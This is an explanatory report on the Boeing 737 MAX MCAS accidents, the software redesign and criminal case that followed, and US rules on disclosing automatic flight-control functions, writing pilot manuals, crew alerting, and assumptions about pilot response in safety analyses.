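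In 2014, Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a presentation that included two slides on the smaller, earlier version of MCAS. Boeing later removed MCAS from the documents it supplied to airlines, and Southwest did not pass the information on to its pilots. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each issued a notice telling crews how to respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, but neither notice mentioned MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on November 10, 2018, twelve days after the accident. Dan Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, called the earlier silence a "huge error of omission."

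Boeing was also slow to disclose a second problem. The aircraft was supposed to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing identified the error in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. In 2020, Congress required fuller disclosure of such systems.

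### Lion Air 610

Before the Lion Air accident, mechanics replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated, so that it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta on October 28, 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew turned off electric trim with the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. They took several minutes to find this solution and had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help, so the flight is limited evidence that other crews could handle the failure.

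The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. The control column vibrated to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to trim the aircraft nose-down. The captain trimmed nose-up each time, and for several minutes this roughly offset MCAS's inputs. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

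Shortly before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. Each MCAS command then moved the stabilizer further than the first officer moved it back, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. The crew never used the cutout switches. In the investigators' simulator tests, two full uncorrected MCAS activations made the column too heavy to pull, so a few incomplete corrections were enough to undo the captain's earlier trimming.

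### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian crew knew about the Lion Air accident and the FAA's revised procedure, and they used the cutout switches. Their left sensor failed just after takeoff on March 10, 2019, and read about 75 degrees, far beyond anything possible in normal flight. Ethiopian investigators reconstructed the trim inputs from the flight data recorder. In the table, one unit is about one degree of stabilizer movement, and lower numbers are further nose-down.

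| Input | Stabilizer setting afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before MCAS activated | 4.6 |
| MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| Pilot trims nose-up briefly | 2.4 |
| MCAS trims nose-down again | 0.4 |
| Pilot trims nose-up for longer | 2.3 |
| Crew uses the cutout switches, and a third MCAS command has no effect | 2.3 |
| More than two minutes later, with electric trim back on, pilot trims nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
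| MCAS trims nose-down for about five seconds | 1.0 |

In total, MCAS moved the stabilizer 5.8 units nose-down and the pilots moved it 2.4 units back. The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also turned off the pilots' electric trim while the stabilizer was still more than two units below its original setting. The pilots could then move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel beside their seats by hand, and the first officer reported that this did not work.

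The manual trim wheel becomes hard to turn when the stabilizer pushes the nose down and the pilots hold the elevator up against it, because the air then loads the stabilizer heavily. The load grows with the square of the airspeed, so it is about 85% greater at 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, than at 250 knots. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft exceeded 340 knots. The crew apparently turned the electric trim back on because they could not move the wheel. They trimmed nose-up only briefly, MCAS activated five seconds later, and they could not recover from the dive that followed.

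After the accidents, the FAA required tests of the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, including measurements of how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up. It concluded that the design met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian crew were flying faster than that, so this finding does not show that they could have turned the wheel.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian accident

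Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the accident to MCAS and traced the false reading to an electrical fault in the sensor. The NTSB and France's BEA, which both took part in the investigation, published objections. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but thought an impact, probably with a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. Both agencies also argued that the report said too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust.

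The three authorities therefore agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down on a false reading, but they disagreed about whether the crew could still have saved the aircraft. The NTSB thought they could have by following the existing procedures, which allowed pilots to relieve the load on the column with electric trim before using the cutout switches. If the crew had trimmed further and reduced thrust, the manual trim wheel would have been easier to turn. But they would have had to do this within seconds, with a stall warning sounding and unreliable airspeed readings. The NTSB's argument supports better training, but it is a weak defense of a design that needed such a precise response to a single sensor failure.

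MCAS would have activated in the same way whether a bird or an electrical fault had produced the false sensor reading. The cause of the sensor failure therefore matters less for judging MCAS than for Boeing's suppliers and for maintenance.

### The 2020 redesign

The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, and approved its return to service in November 2020. The new software compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and prevents MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On both accident aircraft, the readings differed by much more than that. With only two sensors, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so it has to turn MCAS off when they disagree. It also cannot detect a fault that affects both sensors equally by comparing them.

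MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Releasing the trim switch no longer resets it; the angle of attack must first return to a low value. A new limit stops MCAS and speed trim from moving the stabilizer so far that the pilot cannot control the nose with the column alone. This limit works even if the sensor comparison fails to catch a false reading. Pulling the column still does not switch MCAS off, but the pilot can now overpower it that way.

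The review also found that a very unlikely computer fault could move the stabilizer and require a quick response from the pilot. Boeing therefore added a monitor that compares the flight control computers and shuts down erroneous trim commands. The FAA required that safety after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system no longer depend on how quickly the crew completes an emergency procedure, dropping the original design's main assumption that crews would respond quickly enough.

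Boeing also corrected the AOA DISAGREE message and revised or added eight emergency procedures. US airline pilots had to complete special training, which covered MCAS, before flying the aircraft. More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review for over 22 months, and the FAA made all MCAS-related approvals itself. The KC-46 version of MCAS already had much of what the FAA required, such as a second sensor and a limit of one activation.

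### The criminal case

In 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* explains that the charge concerned the information about MCAS that Boeing gave the Aircraft Evaluation Group for the training decision, not the design of MCAS. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. Prosecutors charged Forkner separately, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

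The case against Boeing resumed in 2024, when prosecutors decided that the company had broken the agreement. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash victims* (2026), Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025, the Justice Department offered a new agreement without a guilty plea and asked the court to drop the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programs.

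O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." Some of the families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the agreement. The Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal on March 31, 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported that May that the court had declined to rehear the case.

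Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over MCAS, and no jury has decided whether the company deceived the FAA. Its responsibility for the deaths is a separate matter. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* (Finn, August 2026) reported that the widow of a victim of the Ethiopian crash had heard Boeing accept full responsibility for it in open court.

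## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

Boeing and its critics could both be partly right about MCAS because "disclosure" can mean four things. A manufacturer can describe a function to the regulator during certification, to the airlines that buy the aircraft, and to pilots through manuals and training. It can also design the aircraft to alert the crew when the function acts.

Regulators, airlines and pilots need different information. The regulator has months to check a safety analysis and needs details that no pilot could use. An airline needs enough information to decide what to teach its pilots. A pilot needs to know how to recognize the function from the cockpit and stop it, perhaps within seconds. Information given to one group doesn't necessarily reach the next, as when Southwest saw slides about MCAS that its pilots never received.

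### What manufacturers must tell the FAA

In December 2020, Congress responded to the two accidents by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its disclosure provision, now section 44704(e) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, orders the FAA to require manufacturers to disclose five categories of "safety critical information."

| Category | What the manufacturer must submit |
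|---|---|
| Systems that act without a crew command | Design and operational details, intended functions and failure modes |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | The same, plus the mode annunciations |
| Dangerous failures | Any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome |
| Handling that depends on software | Any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it |
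| System safety assessments | The analysis for every system in the first two categories, and for any other whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic |

The first category is the closest to automatic override. It covers systems that operate something the airplane needs for control, or otherwise change the flight path or airspeed, without a crew command. The FAA's examples in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) include automatic trim, stability augmentation and envelope protection. Envelope protection usually acts while the pilot is giving a command, so the FAA evidently counts a controller that limits a command as one that acts without a command.

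The FAA's explanation also contains a possible loophole. It describes the listed systems as those whose failure or erroneous activation would present a hazardous or catastrophic risk, but neither the statute nor the text of the proposed rule sets such a threshold for systems that change the flight path. With a threshold, the manufacturer's own severity rating would determine whether a function belonged in the category, and a rating that is too low is one of the mistakes a regulator most needs to catch. Such a threshold might have excluded MCAS. Boeing rated one simulated failure as hazardous, but the NTSB and the Indonesian investigators both recorded that it rated unintended MCAS movement in the normal flight envelope as major, one step lower.

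The third category depends on severity alone. A failure that engineers expect once in a billion flight hours still belongs on the list if it would destroy the aircraft. But the manufacturer has to report only what it "anticipates or has concluded," so the list will not include a failure that nobody has thought of. The FAA's examples for the fourth category are MCAS, the pitch augmentation on the Boeing 777, and yaw damper control. These systems differ greatly in how much harm they can do, which suggests that the category is meant to identify dependence on software rather than danger.

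Manufacturers must also report new information and any change to the design or analysis that would "materially alter" an earlier submission. The FAA must set milestones during certification to check whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. If they have, it can write special conditions like those for the A380's envelope protection.

### Scope and penalties

The law covers transport category airplanes under part 25, the FAA's design standards for airliners and larger business jets. It binds anyone who applies for or holds a new or amended type certificate. Including amended certificates was essential because the FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending the older 737's certificate. The law does not cover helicopters, small airplanes or drones.

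It also excludes supplemental type certificates. A company that uses one to add an autopilot to another manufacturer's airliner does not have to submit the five categories, even if its controller has as much authority as the original. Developers of learned controllers may well choose this route, though they would still have to show that the modification meets the ordinary design rules.

A company that knowingly violates the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and a hearing. The FAA must consider the company's size and how long it knew the information without disclosing it. If someone acting for a manufacturer knowingly makes a false statement about the five categories, the FAA must revoke any airline transport pilot certificate that person holds, and may also impose a fine. Revocation would be a serious threat to a test pilot, but most engineers do not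 hold this certificate.

These penalties are small compared with the $243.6 million fine in Boeing's 2025 agreement with the Justice Department, and they do not apply to carelessness. The FAA can still refuse a type certificate, which is probably the stronger incentive.

### The FAA's proposed rule

The statute lets the FAA decide the form, manner and timing of disclosure. Under the January 2024 proposal, an applicant would submit a certification plan with its application and add the safety critical information within a year, and at least six months before it wants its certificate.

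An application for a transport airplane can remain open for five years, so the one-year deadline may fall when much of the design is still provisional. Later updates would then contain much of the useful information. The FAA proposes requiring these within three business days of "discovery." A change would be material if it could affect a showing of compliance, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's decision about how closely to be involved.

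If this rule had applied to MCAS, and Boeing had already submitted a description of the smaller version, the FAA should have heard about the redesign by Monday, April 4, 2016, because Boeing's managers approved it on Wednesday, March 30. But the word "discovery" fits this case badly, because a company does not discover its own design decisions. Boeing could have argued that the period began only when engineers had finished the design.

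The new submissions would go to the FAA itself because the statute applies regardless of any delegation. Nearly every US manufacturer of these airplanes has employees authorized to make certification findings for the FAA, so a manufacturer could otherwise have met its duty by sending the information to another part of the same company.

The proposal is less strict about aircraft already in service. Certificate holders would have 90 days to submit any safety critical information they know of but have not yet submitted. This would cover what their current managers, responsible agents and staff involved in certification know, and they would not have to reexamine old designs or interview former employees. Information already given to the manufacturer's own authorized unit would count as submitted, even if the FAA's staff never saw it. The FAA doesn't expect these submissions to be large.

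The FAA also expects the whole rule to cost manufacturers little, because they already submit most of the information when they show compliance with other rules. The FAA says the rule would still help because it would receive the information earlier and labeled as safety critical. The MCAS case supports this, since different groups of regulators had each received fragments of information about the system. But a label helps only if someone reads the whole submission and understands the system, which a disclosure rule cannot ensure.

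### Interim notices and the missing final rule

The FAA has asked applicants to disclose the information voluntarily while it works on the rule. Its first notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023), took effect in November 2023 and was due to expire a year later. A second version, signed in March 2025, took account of new safety assessment rules, and a third followed on March 24, 2026.

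All three notices call for applicants to mark the safety critical information in their certification plans, and an appendix matches the five categories to existing design rules. The notices also give a better starting point for updates than "discovery." Applicants need not report speculative changes, but should inform the FAA once a change is more likely than not to become part of the design. By that test, Boeing should have reported the MCAS redesign by the time its managers approved it. However, the notices have no legal force and are addressed to applicants rather than holders of existing certificates.

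The FAA had not issued a final disclosure rule by mid-September 2026. The agency says it extended the comment period in 2024 after commenters asked for more time. In September 2025, it still referred to the disclosure rule as proposed in a separate rule on incorrect statements and omissions (Federal Register, 2025). The March 2026 notice described the work as unfinished. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on September 15, lists only one recent final rule, on cockpit voice recorders.

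The law lists what manufacturers must disclose, but almost six years after it passed, there is still no binding deadline or procedure specific to those disclosures. It is unclear how the FAA could penalize a late submission when it has set no due date. Under older rules that remain in force, applicants must submit a safety analysis showing that failures are rare enough, and manufacturers must generally report certain failures, malfunctions and defects within 24 hours. These reports alert the FAA to problems, but they do not give it a complete description of a function that has not yet caused one.

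### Airlines and training

Airlines learn about a function mainly from the manuals, training material and maintenance instructions that come with the aircraft. Section 44704(e) does not entitle them to the information the FAA receives.

Another provision limits what manufacturers can promise airlines about training. Under section 44743 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA must independently review a manufacturer's proposal for pilot training on a new airliner. Until the FAA has set the requirements, the manufacturer may not give buyers assurances about the amount of training without a clear disclaimer, and it may not offer them financial incentives tied to that amount. The House committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX needed simulator training. Such a promise gives the manufacturer a reason to describe a new function as a small change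 to an old one.

This section applies to airliners with at least 30 passenger seats and their cargo versions, so it is narrower than the disclosure law, which also covers business jets.

### What a flight manual must contain

Paragraph (3) of section 44704(e) extends disclosure beyond the FAA to pilots. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe how any system in the first category operates and give procedures for its failure or "aberrant operation." Including aberrant operation is important because a function like MCAS can endanger an aircraft without having failed, and a manual that covered only failures could omit that case.

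Paragraph (3) applies to two manuals. The FAA approves the airplane flight manual, which contains the limitations and essential procedures. Pilots mostly use the flight crew operating manual, which describes the systems in more detail. The January 2024 proposal does not cover manuals, but the FAA can apply paragraph (3) whenever it reviews one.

The paragraph does not mention type certificates, so it arguably also covers an airliner modified under a supplemental certificate. But the penalties apply only to applicants for and holders of ordinary type certificates, so this duty would be harder to enforce against the company that made the modification.

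The FAA's older rules on manual content are more general. Section 25.1581 of its design standards requires any information that pilots need for safe operation because of the airplane's design or handling. Section 25.1585 requires normal, non-normal and emergency procedures, but excludes basic airmanship and matters that the crew cannot control. A manufacturer could once have used this exclusion to justify leaving out a function that works by itself, but that argument is much weaker now because paragraph (3) covers such functions and crews can control how they respond to them. The FAA's advisory circular on flight manuals, AC 25.1581-1, treats the manual as an authoritative source of what a crew needs to fly safely, rather than a full description of the design.

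Europe's certification specifications have matching rules, CS 25.1581 and CS 25.1585. Europe differs more on training, because European Union rules make operational suitability data, including the minimum pilot training syllabus, part of what EASA approves with the type certificate. The rules also require a certification program with the application, much as the FAA now proposes, and reports of possible unsafe conditions within 72 hours. Linking training decisions to design approval should make it harder for one group to decide without knowing what the other knows. But EASA accepted the original 737 MAX under this system in 2017, so the arrangement doesn't work if the manufacturer's description is incomplete.

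### Would more detail overload pilots?

A stronger version of Dennis Muilenburg's objection to describing MCAS in the manual is that different faults can share a remedy. A motor, a switch or software can each make the trim run away, and if the same two switches stop it in every case, the pilot does not need to know the cause. An airliner may have dozens of automatic functions, and describing each one separately could make the common procedure harder to find and encourage pilots to diagnose the problem when they should be acting.

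This is a good reason to keep the procedure common, but pilots have to recognize a situation before they can apply any procedure. MCAS paused and restarted, and pilots who expected runaway trim to be continuous could easily have thought each pause meant the problem was over. They therefore needed to know about the repetition, even though the remedy was the same.

A practical test for what to tell pilots is whether a fact would change what they look for or do. By this test, they need to know what triggers a function, how much authority it has, what cues appear in the cockpit, whether it can act again and how to stop it. They usually do not need to know how software filters a sensor signal. Similarly, under the statute, the FAA receives design details, intended functions and failure modes, while the manual has to contain only a description of the operation and a procedure.

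The objection is more convincing when applied to flight than to training. A pilot reading 240 words per minute can read 40 manual entries of 200 words each in a little over half an hour, which is a small part of learning to fly a new airliner. Remembering the right entry during an emergency is much harder. Manufacturers can help with short procedures and clear alerts while keeping the description in the manual.

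### A manual entry, badly and well written

Suppose a manufacturer develops a function called pitch-up thrust limiting. The engines hang below the wings, so high thrust pushes the nose up, and at low speed the elevator may be too weak to push it down again. The function therefore reduces thrust when the nose is very high. Its first manual entry reads:

> Pitch-up thrust limiting improves handling at low airspeed by optimizing engine thrust. No crew action is required.

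This description could be entirely accurate when the function works, but a pilot would not learn from it that the engines can lose thrust during a climb. It also omits when this happens, how much thrust is lost, and what to do if a sensor is wrong.

To write a better entry, the manufacturer has to work out what the pilot would notice. In a steady climb at angle γ, with thrust T, drag D and weight W,

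sin γ = (T − D) / W

If go-around thrust, which pilots use to climb away from an abandoned landing, is 30% of the aircraft's weight and drag is 12%, the aircraft climbs at about 2,550 feet per minute at 140 knots. If the function removes a quarter of the thrust, the climb rate falls to about 1,490 feet per minute.

With one engine out, thrust is only 15% of the weight, and drag rises to perhaps 13%. The aircraft then climbs at about 280 feet per minute. If the function removes a quarter of the remaining thrust, the aircraft descends at about 250 feet per minute. No manual entry could make that acceptable close to the ground. Since one engine also pushes the nose up less, the designers could disable the function after an engine failure, and the new entry assumes that they have:

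> Pitch-up thrust limiting reduces thrust on both engines, without a pilot command, when the flaps are extended, airspeed is below 140 knots and the nose is more than 20 degrees up. It does not act after an engine failure. It can remove a quarter of go-around thrust in five seconds, and the rate of climb may fall by about 1,000 feet per minute. An amber THRUST LIMITED message appears, a chime sounds and engine speed falls, but the thrust levers stay forward. Thrust returns when the nose drops below 15 degrees, though the function can act again. A false pitch reading can trigger the function during a normal go-around and keep thrust low until the crew switches it off. If THRUST LIMITED appears and the standby display shows less than 20 degrees nose-up, the crew should hold the normal climb attitude, set the THRUST LIMIT switch to OFF, and then push forward as thrust returns, because the nose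 will tend to rise. The function then stays off until landing, and the crew should keep the nose below 15 degrees at speeds under 140 knots.

The entry leaves out the test results, the calculation behind the 20-degree threshold and how the computers compare pitch sensors, all of which the FAA would need. It does include the side effects of switching the function off, which removes a protection for the rest of the flight and brings back thrust that raises the nose.

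Some pilots might still find that comparing against the standby display takes too long near the ground. The manufacturer would have to test this with ordinary crews, and might then simplify the procedure or change the design.

### Alerts and mode annunciations

A pilot who knows the manual well may still not realize that a function has just acted. Section 25.1322 of the FAA's design standards requires alerts to help the crew identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do. The three levels of alert are warnings, for conditions that require immediate awareness and an immediate response; cautions, for conditions that require immediate awareness and a later response; and advisories, for conditions that require awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

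The invented thrust function has an amber message with a chime because the aircraft still climbs at almost 1,500 feet per minute after a false activation. If the designers had left the function active after an engine failure, the resulting descent would call for a red warning, though changing the function would be better.

A separate rule, section 25.1329, covers autopilots and autothrottles. It requires the display to show the current mode, any mode waiting to engage, and any mode change the system makes by itself. In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the FAA explains that pilots may have to change how they control the airplane when the mode changes. The position of a selector switch is not enough, because the system may have changed modes since the pilot set it. When the autopilot disengages, the pilots must receive a visual and audible warning. For the autothrottle, a caution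 is enough.

These rules leave a gap for functions like MCAS. The autopilot rule does not cover a function that works in the background while the pilot flies by hand. Section 25.672, on stability augmentation, requires a warning of failures that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about them. But when a function works correctly and acts on a false reading, the software may not detect a failure or an abnormal condition, so it gives no alert.

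Section 25.1302 partly fills the gap by requiring cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where it matters to the crew's tasks, and to let the crew intervene. The principle is sound, but it does not specify a light or sound for each automatic movement. Such a requirement would be excessive, since a yaw damper makes small corrections throughout the flight and the crew would soon ignore a light that flickered with each one. An alert makes more sense when a movement is large enough that the pilot must respond, or when the function is close to the limit of its authority.

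### The crew-alerting law

Both 737 MAX crews faced several alerts at once, which can hide the most important one. According to the FAA, conflicting airspeed readings on the Ethiopian flight also disabled the autothrottle, so the engines stayed at takeoff thrust.

Since December 27, 2022, section 44744 of the U.S. Code has barred the FAA from issuing a type certificate for a transport category airplane unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories. The system must also help the crew prioritize corrective actions and respond to failures. The law exempts applications made before December 27, 2020. This exemption protects designs that were already well advanced, but it also lets manufacturers keep building airplanes with older alerting systems.

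Congress separately required the 737 MAX to have a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system," which can provide an additional estimate when the two physical sensors disagree, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed alerts. The FAA can accept equivalent changes, and Boeing has to pay for the improvements. New aircraft need them starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and every 737 MAX in operation needs them within three years of that certification.

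The FAA (2026) approved the smaller 737-7 on August 3, with changes to its alerting system and flight control software. That approval did not start either deadline, because both depend on certification of the 737-10. Because Congress tied the deadlines to that certification rather than to calendar dates, any delay in approving the 737-10 also postpones the improvements that the law requires for all the other versions.

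## What a safety analysis may assume about the operator's response

An alert helps only if the crew responds to it in time, and a manufacturer has to predict that response before any airline pilot flies the aircraft. The prediction affects the design because if engineers can assume that pilots will quickly stop a false activation, they may be able to use one sensor instead of two or three.

Section 25.1309 of the FAA's design standards governs most of these predictions. It limits how often each failure condition may occur, depending on its severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can comply, expresses these limits as average probabilities per flight hour.

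### Severity classes and probability targets

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, though manufacturers need not calculate it |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
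| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. If each failure condition had the maximum probability allowed for its category, a major one would occur about 750 times in the life of the fleet and a hazardous one seven or eight times. A catastrophic one would have about a 7% chance of occurring at all.

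The figure of one in a billion goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They assumed that an airplane has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the rate for system-caused accidents equally among them. The target is therefore a share of a rough overall limit and was not derived from observed failures. The FAA keeps it because airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe, but warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

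In addition to the probability requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however reliable the component is.

### Fault trees

Engineers often check these targets with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must happen together, and engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and engineers add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when all of them are small.

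For illustration, suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and a controller pushes the nose down whenever its sensor reads high. With one sensor, false activations also occur once in 100,000 hours. This is acceptable for a major failure condition but 100 times too often for a hazardous one. If the controller acts only when two sensors both read high, the tree has an AND gate, and the probability of two independent false readings in the same hour is

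10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is ten times better than the catastrophic target. But the sensors may not be independent. If one fault in a thousand affects both, for instance because a mechanic made the same mistake on each side, false activations occur about once in 100 million hours, and the design misses the target by a factor of ten. This is why the FAA requires manufacturers to look for common causes before they multiply anything.

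### How a pilot's response changes the class

Before building a fault tree, a manufacturer has to decide how severe the failure condition is. To do this, it carries out a functional hazard assessment, considering what would happen if each function of the airplane stopped working or worked incorrectly. The effect often depends on how the pilots respond. A tail surface that moves nose-down for ten seconds may destroy the airplane if nobody reacts, but may only add to the crew's workload if a pilot trims back at once.

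The FAA accepts the crew's ability to recognize a failure and limit its effects as a reason to put the failure in a lower severity class. The crew's response must not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. If the crew can recognize the indications and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the corrective action as "satisfactorily accomplished." In a fault tree, this amounts to giving a missed response a probability of zero.

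Reclassifying a false activation from catastrophic to major in this way relaxes the target by a factor of 10,000. It also removes the ban on single failures, so an assumption about pilots can make the one-sensor design above acceptable.

The classes themselves are also somewhat circular. A failure is hazardous if it overloads the crew so much that they "cannot be relied upon" to do their tasks properly. An analyst who assumes a prompt, correct response has already ruled out this overload. If the analyst then omits possible causes of overload, such as other alerts, nothing later in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

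### One missed response in 10,000

How reliable would pilots have to be to justify such an assumption? Suppose, again for illustration, that a false activation occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and is catastrophic unless the crew counters it. If p is the probability that they fail to counter it, the catastrophic target requires

10⁻⁵ × p ≤ 10⁻⁹

so p can be at most 1 in 10,000. The FAA lets applicants miss this target by a factor of about three, because failure rates are never precise, which would raise the limit to 3 in 10,000.

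Published estimates of human error are much higher for unfamiliar emergencies. *HEART* (Williams, 1986), a method for estimating error rates in industrial work, puts the chance of error at 55% for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed with no real idea of the consequences. For a very familiar, well-practiced routine task, the estimate is 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000, which still slightly exceeds the limit.

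Williams also gives multipliers for conditions that make errors more likely. At full strength, unfamiliarity multiplies the error rate by 17, too little time by 11, and a signal hard to pick out from others by 10. These conditions correspond fairly well to a function the pilots were not told about, an emergency close to the ground, and several alerts at once. The table adds these conditions one at a time to the routine task.

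| Conditions | Chance that the crew fails | Accidents per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, well-practiced task | 0.04% | 4 |
| The function is unfamiliar | 0.7% | 68 |
| There is also too little time | 7.5% | 750 |
| Other alerts also obscure the problem | 75% | 7,500 |

The last row is a rough guide at best. Multiplying the factors assumes that they act separately, and applying each at full strength gives something close to a worst case. Williams's estimates are also for industrial workers in general, and airline pilots train for emergencies more than most of them do. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of several thousand for the last case to meet the target.

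*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) estimates that when one abnormal event occurs at a nuclear power station, the control room team has a 10% chance of not having diagnosed it after ten minutes. The chance falls to 1 in 10,000 only after about an hour, and each further event at nearly the same time adds roughly ten minutes. Much of this is based on expert judgment, and diagnosing a reactor fault takes longer than trimming an airplane. Still, pilots who have to work out what is wrong before they can act face a similar task with far less time.

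Repeated activations make the required reliability harder to reach. If a crew had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to counter each activation, independently of the others, the chance of failing at least once in 20 activations would be about 1 in 500. Real activations are not independent, because a crew that has understood the problem will probably keep countering it. But each repetition also adds work and gives a pilot who is tired or has just taken over the controls another chance to respond too little.

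Sustained false MCAS activations occurred on three known 737 MAX flights, and two of those flights crashed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the crews' failure rate runs from about 9% to 99%. Any unreported flights on which the crew handled the problem would lower the estimate. But if the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would have been about 1 in 33 million.

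### Recognition and reaction times

Certification guidance usually divides a pilot's response into recognizing the failure and reacting to it. Under the FAA's autopilot guidance, a test pilot who simulates a failure in climb, cruise or descent waits three seconds after the recognition point before starting to recover. In maneuvering flight the delay is one second, on the assumption that a pilot who is maneuvering is more attentive. Both delays start only after the pilot has recognized the failure, and recognizing it is often harder than reacting to it.

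Other guidance does not give a time. The FAA's flight test guide, in the version that Boeing used for the 737 MAX, says that pilots will take "immediate action" to relieve high control forces by trimming or by changing the configuration or flight conditions. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this statement is part of a definition of short-term forces, which a pilot has to hold only briefly. The statement is a reasonable basis for deciding which force limit applies in a flight test, but it is much weaker evidence that an airline crew will trim promptly during a confusing failure.

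In the Ethiopian accident, the captain first trimmed against MCAS about 12 seconds after it began moving the stabilizer, and about three seconds after that first nine-second movement had ended. In Boeing's 2012 simulator test, one response took about four seconds and the other more than ten. MCAS could move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten.

Surprise makes responses less consistent as well as slower. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that are part of their regular training. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They knew how to handle all three, so they mostly lacked practice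 in recognizing them without a cue from the training schedule. A function that the manual omits would presumably be even harder to recognize.

Simulator studies can expose a bad assumption, but they cannot confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If 10% of crews would fail to counter an activation, a test with 20 crews has an 88% chance of showing at least one failure. But if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crews with no failures, and none of the crews could know in advance that the activation would happen.

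### What the MCAS analysis left out

Boeing made four assumptions about pilots when it assessed the hazards of MCAS, and told the NTSB that it used them for the flight controls of all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure; that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength; that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces; and that trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorized. All four assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance at the time.

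Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they could feel the column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, or the stall warning and other alerts that came with it on the accident flights. The accident crews therefore had several problems to recognize instead of the one tested in the simulator.

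Boeing explained that the test concerned the response to an MCAS movement, whatever its cause. This is partly reasonable, because the severity of a failure condition depends on its effects, and many causes can have the same effect. But the same failed sensor also caused the other alerts, so an assessment that covered only the stabilizer could not show how pilots would decide which problem to deal with first.

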